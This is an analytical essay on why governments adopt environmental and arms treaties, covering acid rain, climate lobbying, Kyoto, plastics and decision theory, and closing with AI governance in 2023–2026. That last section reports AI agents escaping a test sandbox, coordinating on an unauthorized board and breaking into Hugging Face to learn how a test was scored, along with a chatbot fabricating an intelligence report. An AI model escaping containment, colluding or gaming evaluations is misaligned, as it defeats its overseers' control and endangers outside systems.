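When Congress required large sulfur cuts in 1990, the politics had changed more than the science, and scientists like Krug had not changed their minds. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, was Senate majority leader until 1989 and kept acid rain bills from coming to a vote. His successor, George Mitchell, came from Maine, where the wind brought other states' pollution. The new president, George H. W. Bush, also wanted a law. The act that passed let power companies trade emission permits. Opponents had called controls a billion-dollar solution to a million-dollar problem, but the cuts cost much less than the industry had predicted.

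### The Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, started the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 with 16 member organizations. American industry had just been forced to accept binding cuts in CFCs, and the coalition's founders wanted to prevent the same from happening with carbon dioxide. Membership peaked at 79 in 1991. On average, about 45 percent of the members were electric utilities or coal, steel and rail companies, and only 15 percent were from oil and gas. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) reconstructed the coalition's history from tax records, testimony, archives and interviews.

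By 1990 the coalition's main arguments were that the science was uncertain, that emissions cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries would have to take part. In its first economic study, the coalition claimed that cutting emissions by 20 percent by 2000 would raise the cost of power by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's later studies, has said that they deliberately did not fully examine the cost of doing nothing.

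In 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them. The coalition urged the Senate to approve the convention, then lobbied for voluntary measures at home. President Bill Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied entirely on such measures. But in Berlin in April 1995, governments agreed to negotiate binding limits for rich countries.

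The argument from uncertainty became much harder to make that December, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". That month, the coalition's own scientific advisers told it in an internal memo that nearly all the arguments from scientists who denied such an influence were false.

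The coalition then joined a campaign against Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC chapter on attribution. Critics, including Frederick Seitz in the Wall Street Journal, accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons and of evading peer review. Seitz was a physicist who had once run a research program for a tobacco company. Santer had revised the chapter late to take account of comments from governments and other scientists. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, explained this publicly, and most governments found the charges baseless.

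The attack on Santer was unpleasant for him, but it did not stop the parties to the climate convention from endorsing the IPCC report in July 1996. An IPCC official later called the coalition's effort "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition that October. From then on, the coalition relied mostly on arguments about cost and fairness.

### Exxon's own projections

Like the coalition, the oil company Exxon received private advice that differed from its public statements. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists to test how well Exxon had predicted warming. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections between them. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually with academic partners, and took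 the other four from other researchers.

The study compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. It counted a projection as accurate if the predicted and observed trends matched within the margin of error. By this standard, 10 of the 16 were accurate. A good climate model can still produce a wrong projection if it is given the wrong future emissions. After correcting for this, 12 of the 16 were accurate. When each graph or table was counted once, instead of each emissions scenario separately, 10 of 12 were accurate without the correction and 9 of 12 with it. The study's headline figure of 63 to 83 percent is the range of these results.

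A projection with a wide margin of error passes such a test more easily, so the study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.15°C has a quarter of the no-warming forecast's error and scores about 75 percent. The Exxon projections averaged 67 percent, and a set of 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 percent. The average predicted warming was also almost the same, at 0.20°C per decade for Exxon and 0.19°C for the others.

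The company described the science very differently in public. A 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. Company documents from 1979 to 1985 had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the IPCC reported detecting it in 1995.

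Two of the study's three authors have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies, but the documents are public and others can repeat the calculation. The results are strong evidence that Exxon misled people. They are weaker evidence of why governments failed to act, because governments did not depend on Exxon for their science. Government researchers knew as much as Exxon's did, and Exxon's scientists had published some of their projections in journals.

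### Why the Senate would not ratify

On July 25, 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to finish the new climate agreement, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It said the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy, or one that limited rich countries' emissions without requiring developing countries to limit theirs in the same period. The Berlin decision of 1995 had already exempted developing countries from new commitments, so the Senate was objecting to the basis of the talks.

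The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required rich countries as a group to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was 7 percent. Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

Oreskes and Conway attribute much of the American retreat on climate to an organized effort to cast doubt on the science. In their account, Seitz, Nierenberg and a few other physicists who rose to prominence during the Cold War came to see environmental regulation as a threat to free markets. Their think tank, the George C. Marshall Institute, first defended Reagan's missile shield and then challenged the science on one environmental problem after another. In *From nuclear winter to climate change*, Oreskes (2015) accepts that inertia, money, power and vested interests also help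 explain why governments have done so little.

Brulle credits the coalition with contributing to the Senate vote. Its chief executive, William O'Keefe, said that it met members of Congress every week and helped Byrd and Hagel gather support. Bush's officials met the coalition in June 2001 with talking points stating that he had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". Brulle told Grist that the campaign had achieved "enormous success" on a budget of no more than $2 million a year. But O'Keefe, as a lobbyist, had good reason to exaggerate the coalition's influence, and so did officials who wanted to flatter an ally. The coalition may also have succeeded on such a small budget because politicians already wanted to do what it asked.

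The resolution did not dispute that people were warming the planet, so senators could vote for it without doubting the science. The industry's biggest advertising campaign, which cost $13 million, started in September 1997, too late to affect the July vote. After Kyoto, the coalition and its partners tried to raise money for another campaign, but one coalition official said "the appetite just wasn't there". Most member companies thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate had already made ratification impossible.

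The cost of meeting the Kyoto targets also differed between countries. American emissions in 1997 were roughly 10 percent above the 1990 level, so the United States would have had to cut them by about 15 percent. Emissions in Britain and Germany were well below 1990 levels before either country had done much about the climate, because Britain was replacing coal with natural gas for other reasons and Germany had closed many of East Germany's factories since 1990. Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002, missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011.

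Ratification needed 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. Even if the five who did not vote on the resolution had all supported Kyoto, the administration would have needed 62 of the 95 who voted for it. The unanimous vote overstates the opposition, because some senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, supported the resolution and read its conditions loosely. But it is very unlikely that 67 senators would have approved Kyoto even if the coalition had never existed, because Byrd would still have represented coal miners, and China and India would still have refused limits.

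The campaigns may have had more influence on how costly senators thought the treaty would be. One coalition-sponsored study put the direct cost at $2,700 for a family of four. A trade newspaper, citing another such study, reported possible losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. Kyoto's high cost and the campaigns are therefore not entirely rival explanations, because the campaigns helped shape what people believed about the cost.

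### Climate policy after the exemptions

The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed much of the Senate's earlier objection because it requires every country, including China and India, to submit a plan for limiting emissions and lets each choose its own target. President Donald Trump still ordered the United States to withdraw for a second time in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the 1992 framework convention and the IPCC. Costs and exemptions explain these decisions less well than they explain the Senate's 1997 vote.

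Direct pressure from the big oil companies doesn't explain them well either. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, had publicly urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement. The earlier campaigns may have helped make doubt about climate science part of Republican politics, where it no longer depends on the companies' support. But this effect is hard to separate from the party's general dislike of regulation.

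The US government now produced some of the doubt itself. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five scientists known for disagreeing with the IPCC, who argued that warming would do less economic damage than most people believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In September the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. The agency still revoked the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate these gases from cars.

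### The plastics talks

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. Talks in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a treaty, and a short session in February 2026 did little more than elect a new chairman.

The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks is whether to limit plastic production. About 100 countries supported a proposal in Busan to address production. Most plastic is made from oil and gas, and Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers wanted a treaty about waste. In 2025 the United States also opposed limits on production. Chemical companies, too, prefer to talk about recycling and waste collection. The Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that wants production limits, counted 234 industry lobbyists at the Geneva talks.

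Hardly anyone at the talks denies that plastic is accumulating in the oceans, although its effects on human health are less certain. The negotiators have worked by consensus, so a few oil exporters can delay the text. Those governments don't need lobbyists to tell them what a limit on production would cost them.

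## Two explanations compared: expert networks and national interests

At the plastics talks, governments that accept much the same evidence want very different treaties. Political scientists have two well-known explanations for this kind of behavior. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) argues that networks of experts shape what governments think they want. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) argues that governments compare how much a problem hurts them with what it would cost to fix. Interests better explain why states disagree at a given moment, while expert networks help explain why a state changes its mind.

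### Experts and uncertain leaders

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, and standards for judging evidence about it. They also want to apply their knowledge to the same policy problems, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

Few groups have all four. Lobbyists share a policy aim but usually keep it when evidence contradicts their case, whereas Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate. Members of a profession share methods but not necessarily a policy aim, so economists are a profession, while Keynesian economists might be an epistemic community. The American and Soviet seismologists who met at Geneva in 1959 don't qualify, because they had the same training but could not agree on how to interpret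 the same data. The scientists behind the 1985 ozone assessment came much closer to having all four.

Leaders need such experts most when they are uncertain. A minister knows roughly who will gain and lose on a familiar issue, but on a new technical one may not know which policy would serve the country, or even which would help the government stay in power. Out of habit, many leaders still don't ask for help until there is a crisis, which researchers sometimes cause themselves by publishing an alarming result. Experts can then explain what is happening, predict the effects of different policies and help the government decide what its interests are.

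Leaders may also consult experts because they want support for a decision they have already made, someone to share the blame if it fails, or an excuse to wait. Haas thinks experts consulted for these reasons sometimes move policy in a direction the leaders did not intend.

A government can easily ignore advice from outside, so experts have more lasting influence when they hold official posts. In ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, they write background papers, brief diplomats and draw up the list of options. A minister who chooses from that list accepts the experts' judgment about what to leave out. If members of the same network advise several governments, the delegations may arrive at the talks already agreeing about the problem.

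Agreement among experts doesn't always favor a treaty. In talks on international commodity markets, new research convinced the participants that cooperation would not benefit them all, and the effort collapsed. Haas also accepts that the distribution of power among states limits what experts can achieve. He tries to explain experts' influence whether or not their advice is correct. German forest scientists had great influence in the early 1980s with a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

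Haas recommends showing that a network mattered by comparing countries where it was active with countries where it was not, and policy before and after it became active. This is laborious, and the studies he introduces, including Adler's on arms control and Peterson's on whaling, mostly start from a group of experts already known to have been involved. Researchers who choose cases this way can learn how experts gain influence but not how often they fail to gain it.

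### Vulnerability and cost

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta need much less information. They sort countries by vulnerability, or how much damage a country suffers from the problem, and by abatement cost, or what it would have to spend to reduce the problem. They measure the cost as a share of national income so that large and small countries are comparable.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
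| **Low abatement cost** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High abatement cost** | Draggers | Intermediates |

Pushers should demand strict rules, and draggers should resist them. Bystanders and intermediates should fall in between, because bystanders could act cheaply but have little reason to, and intermediates have good reason to act but would find it expensive.

In a later review of their work, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that these predictions were largely correct for the ozone talks. Countries also became more willing to accept strict rules as the cost of replacing CFCs fell. But the scheme fit two important countries badly. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks.

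For acid rain, the scheme explained only the pushers well. Most of the other countries were passive, whichever group they belonged to. The data may be part of the problem. For ozone, the two political scientists tried to use what decision makers knew in the early 1980s, but for acid rain they measured vulnerability with figures from 1991, six years after the Helsinki Protocol. They argue that each country's underlying vulnerability had not changed much, which is reasonable for soils and lakes. But the West German government went from behaving like a dragger in 1979 to behaving like a pusher in 1983 as its beliefs about its soils changed, though the soils were the same.

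The results for climate change are weaker. Ian Rowlands classified 24 countries by their exposure to rising seas and damage to farming, and by the cost of cutting emissions. Eleven behaved as the scheme predicted. Rowlands concluded that the approach might be helpful, but he was predicting only three kinds of behavior (leading, resisting and staying passive). If all three were equally likely, random guesses would get about eight countries right on average, and would match or beat the scheme about one time in seven. Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), found that the scheme predicted a country's position exactly about a third of the time, compared with about a quarter for guessing among the four possible categories.

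Individual leaders may account for some of the cases that the two explanations get wrong. In interviews about climate policy in five rich countries, Yasuko Kawashima found that Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions, while people in the other four worried about the damage from warming. This fits the national-interest explanation. But leaders in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had also pushed for cuts regardless of the scientific evidence or the cost, which neither explanation covers.

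### When joining pays

Sorting countries into high and low has a more basic limitation. A country can have high costs compared with its neighbors and still gain far more than it spends. To find out whether a treaty is worth joining, a government has to compare the two amounts directly. In the simplest version, it should join if

probability of harm × damage avoided > cost of complying

Suppose a chemical may be making people sick. Complying with a treaty would cost one country $6 billion and would save it $40 billion in damage if the chemical is harmful. While scientists think there is a 10 percent chance of harm, the expected saving is $4 billion and the government should refuse to join. If a study raises the chance to 25 percent, the expected saving rises to $10 billion and the government should join. A cheap substitute that cut the cost of complying to $3 billion would also make joining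 worthwhile, even if the chance of harm stayed at 10 percent.

Evidence about whether cheating can be detected also matters. Suppose the chance of harm is 25 percent, but the government expects so much cheating that the treaty would prevent only half the damage. The expected saving falls to $5 billion, less than the original cost of $6 billion.

The calculation should count only the damage that the country avoids by joining. If the other parties will cut their emissions anyway, and this country's own emissions cause a tenth of its damage, joining saves it $4 billion at most. At a 25 percent chance of harm, the expected saving is at most $1 billion, and the government would do better to stay out and let the others pay. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged this by making it expensive to stay out.

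Sunstein (2007) uses a comparison of this kind in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* to explain why the United States supported the ozone treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Following the economist Scott Barrett, he argues that the benefits of CFC controls to Americans far exceeded the costs, and that the United States would have gained even if it had made the required cuts alone. Official American estimates put the benefits in the trillions of dollars and the costs in the tens of billions. With round figures of $1 trillion and $20 billion, the controls are worthwhile if there is more than a 2 percent chance that CFCs are harmful, so a government that accepted such figures did not need to wait for proof.

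The figures depended on value judgments as well as atmospheric science. The main benefit was better health for Americans, much of it decades away, so its estimated value depended on how heavily the analysts discounted the future. At 2 percent a year, a dollar of damage 50 years from now counts as 37 cents today, but at 6 percent only 5 cents. Sunstein notes that the American analysts chose a relatively low rate, which suggests some generosity toward future Americans.

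In the example of the two paper mills, each state shut off its own waste without a treaty once the damage was high enough. The United States had reason to want a treaty even if acting alone would have benefited it. Foreign CFCs also thin the ozone over America, so it stood to gain much more if other countries made cuts too.

Comparing costs and benefits explains less about how governments reached their decisions. The Reagan administration nearly dropped its support for strong controls in 1987, although the case for them was supposedly overwhelming. Europeans were also at risk of skin cancer, yet their governments resisted strong controls for longer. In both places, decisions depended partly on whom the government listened to.

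Prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that the United States would spend a great deal and gain little, and some influential ones suggested that it would lose overall even with full compliance. Sunstein argues only that American officials of both parties saw the protocol as a bad deal, and doesn't vouch for the studies. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He may be right, but that wouldn't refute Sunstein, because officials can act on a cost-benefit analysis even if it is unsound.

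### Uncertain thresholds

Some kinds of damage may arrive suddenly once pollution passes a threshold. Barrett (2013) showed mathematically that countries can easily coordinate to stay below the threshold if they know where it is and the benefits of avoiding it are high compared with the costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but cooperation usually collapses if countries are unsure where the threshold is.

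Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this idea on 50 groups of ten people playing for real money. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

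When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In other groups, the players knew only that the threshold lay within a range, with every number in it equally likely.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
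| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The sharp drop follows from what each player gains by contributing. Suppose the threshold is between 140 and 160 and the group's total is already in that range. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, which is worth €0.75 to the player who contributes it. With the €0.05 that every chip earns, the player gets back €0.80 for a chip that costs €1. A selfish player will therefore keep the money, even though the chip is worth €8 to the whole group. If the range is only 145 to 155, the chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and returns €1.55 to the player, so even a selfish player will contribute.

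Scientists might narrow the range of possible thresholds while governments are still negotiating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a ten-round game. Groups of six had $240 between them and lost 90 percent of what they had left if they contributed less than the threshold. When they knew the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups contributed enough. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten reached $120, the average threshold. Other groups started with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through. Four of ten groups reached $120 when the warning narrowed the range to $84–$156, and seven of ten did when it narrowed the range to $108–$132. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance.

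*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* describes a later, larger experiment by the same researchers, with 750 people. When the threshold required three quarters of a group's money, only 64 percent of groups reached it, even knowing exactly where it was. When groups knew only a wide range for the threshold, 28 percent contributed the average amount needed. Some groups started with a lower range and learned halfway through that the threshold was nearer the high figure. They contributed more after the warning but were not significantly more likely to reach the higher amount. Precise knowledge of a threshold therefore helps less when the required sacrifice is large.

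These games were played for small sums, without the trade penalties, payments and lobbyists of real talks. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know the odds, as governments usually don't. Still, governments have made agreements without knowing a threshold. The Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut was not based on one, and the American government had less need for one because it expected to gain from its own cuts anyway. A precise threshold matters most when each country would prefer to leave the cuts to others.

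### Which knowledge matters

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov distinguishes between knowing how large a problem is and knowing how it affects other countries. He found that information about consequences across borders matters more for reaching an agreement. In 1987 scientists had not measured a clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, so they knew little about the extent of the damage. But they had good reason to think that CFCs from any country would expose people everywhere to more ultraviolet light. With forests, by contrast, researchers can measure how much a country clears, but it is harder to show how the clearing harms its neighbors, and governments have never agreed on a binding global treaty to stop it.

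This finding is consistent with both explanations. A government can't compare costs and benefits until it knows how other countries' behavior affects its own people, and experts are usually the ones who can tell it.

But knowledge of effects across borders can also divide governments. The OECD study of sulfur divided them by giving Scandinavia, but not Britain, a reason to want limits. Such knowledge helps most when it shows that governments share the danger.

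### Whether the explanations compete

Haas and his critics agree more than the names of their explanations suggest. Haas says that experts help governments identify their interests. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accept that decision makers respond to perceived ecological risk, which is informed by science and can change while the environment stays the same. They say the same about costs. On this view, experts estimate the risks and costs, and governments compare them and act on the result.

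The two explanations lead to different expectations when a country's experts recommend a large sacrifice. In the following cases, the experts prevailed when their advice required little sacrifice. Thatcher overruled her own environment department on sulfur, and whale biologists had the most influence once Antarctic whaling was no longer profitable. Nixon took his scientists' advice on biological weapons but not on missile defense.

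Experts also mattered because they were part of the reason some governments had little to lose from restrictions. Nixon's advisers had told him how little biological weapons were worth, and the search for CFC substitutes was partly a result of the science.

Neither explanation accounts well for the whaling moratorium. The commission's scientists had not recommended it, and most of the governments that voted for it would be bystanders in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's table, since they had no whalers and no stake in the whales.

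The table below scores the main decisions by what governments knew or expected at the time. The scores are rough judgments. "Attribution" refers to the cause of the harm. It was not at issue for two of the weapons treaties, where officials argued mostly about usefulness. For weapons, "substitutes" means other ways of meeting the same military need.

Governments' decisions to join these treaties track the burden of complying more closely than any other factor. The burden was heavy for some large polluters under the Helsinki and Kyoto protocols, and some of them stayed out of each. It was light under the Montreal Protocol, which governments accepted before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, and under the Biological Weapons Convention, which they accepted without any verification. But the United States has still not ratified the Stockholm Convention, even though complying would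 be a light burden.

| Decision | Attribution | Shared vulnerability | Cost to the main states | Substitutes | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Strong for exposure, weak for illness | High | Low | Underground tests | Strong |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Not at issue | Uneven | Low for the United States | Nuclear and chemical weapons | None |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Not at issue | High | Low | Threat of retaliation | Strong |
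| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Strong for past declines, disputed for some stocks | Low | Low for most voters, high for whaling countries | Other oils and meat | Partial |
| Helsinki Protocol on sulfur, 1985 | Strong for lakes, weak for German forests | Uneven | High for coal users | Sulfur filters, at a high price | Partial |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partial | High | Low | In development | Partial |
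| INF Treaty and START, 1987 and 1991 | Disputed (nuclear winter) | High | Moderate | Remaining nuclear weapons | Strong |
| Ozone amendments, 1990 and 1992 | Strong | High | Low | Mostly available | Partial |
| Oslo Protocol on sulfur, 1994 | Strong for lakes | Uneven | Falling | Natural gas and filters | Partial |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Fairly strong | Uneven | High for the United States | Few | Partial |
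| Stockholm Convention, 2001 | Strong | Uneven, highest in the Arctic | Low for rich countries | Available, except for some uses of DDT | Partial |

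## Evidence about AI and how governments have responded, 2023–2026

No treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, belongs in that table yet. By early December 2026, governments had created two expert bodies to assess AI, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But no international agreement limited how powerful a system companies could build or required systems to pass any test before release.

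The US–China agreement came two months after AI agents broke into an outside company during a test, and such incidents probably shaped its content. But evidence of danger may not be why the two governments reached the agreement, since it required little of either one and officials worked it out during trade talks.

### Two bodies that assess AI for governments

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, warning that advanced AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a review of the evidence, which became the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD named advisers to it. A second edition followed in February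 2026. The report summarizes research on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

The first edition described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that wait for strong evidence of a risk may be unprepared when the harm arrives, while those that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It approved the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel's central warning, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 1, 2026, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes much the same dilemma as the earlier report, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio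 belongs to this panel too, so the two assessments are not fully independent of each other.

Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, criticized the panel's design a few weeks before its report appeared. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own researchers' unfavorable findings. This is a possible conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone slanted the report.

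Oweke also worries about speed. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, which allows extensive review. The AI panel must report every year and can publish short briefs with even less scrutiny. Governments left its working rules vague because they could not agree on them. Oweke's old bloc had wanted governments to have more say over the panel and rich countries had refused, so he is not a detached critic. But the panel does have to trade some scrutiny for speed, because a review of AI that took six years would be badly out of date when it appeared.

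### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The company meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

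The cause was therefore fairly clear within weeks. The agents had escaped an environment meant to contain them and had cooperated in ways their developer had not approved. METR's finding about motive is less alarming in that it does not suggest hostility toward Hugging Face or people, but more alarming in that many ordinary tasks could give an agent a similar reason to look for information it isn't supposed to have. A single investigation can't show how often this would happen.

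OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning an event that causes limited harm, or nearly causes harm, and reveals a larger danger. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

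Counts of AI incidents rose sharply. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", Huxiu, 2026) cites a Stanford count of 362 AI safety incidents in 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. It also cites a British research center that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by August 2026, 306 of them in July. These figures are hard to interpret because they also rise when more people use AI or report problems.

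The incident that came closest to a military clash involved a much simpler failure. Huxiu retells a CNN report of September 18 that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon would not comment and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

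### From Geneva to Shenzhen

On July 6 and 7, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the UN set up for discussion. The talks started from the scientific panel's report. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

The more specific commitments came from talks between the United States and China. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for a summit. They discussed trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line, and he named runaway agents among the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

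China's president, Xi Jinping, then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments published almost identical sentences on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints side by side. The governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

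Neither government publicly defined an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). American officials had proposed covering incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

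The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the Chinese text came out, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

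Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on November 10, saying the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. The published accounts describe no agreed testing methods or threshold for an alert. It is unclear from them whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue or only discussed AI around the leaders' meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the trip to oppose global rules that could constrain AI.

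The main result on AI came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions of the agreement, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only a "major military operation". The first version would restrict a defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but the second would probably allow it.

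China's official account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua reports no agreement on military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a shared text neither government could easily hold the other to what was said.

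The statement also goes only modestly beyond one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Human involvement is also a weak safeguard by itself. People were involved throughout the cargo ship episode. Some believed the chatbot and prepared the boarding, and one checked the chatbot's work and stopped the boarding.

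### Talks, declarations and binding limits

Headlines about an AI "deal" can refer to very different things. The table separates the main ones by what governments actually took on.

| Step | Kind | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Declaration | Recognize the risks and cooperate on research |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used |
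| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Talks | None beyond discussion |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks | Exchange views |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Political promise | Set up a line, with no public threshold for using it |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Spoken statement | Keep humans involved in military decisions, by the American account |

As of early December 2026, no treaty limited frontier AI. Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty, and it sets no limit on the capabilities of AI systems.

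The strictest rules were domestic or European. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month (Reuters, December 2026). California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

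### Why Washington and Beijing agreed

The September agreement has at least four possible explanations: the incidents, the experts' warnings, cyberattacks and the wider trade negotiations. The four tests of influence from the start of this history are more useful for assessing some of these explanations than others.

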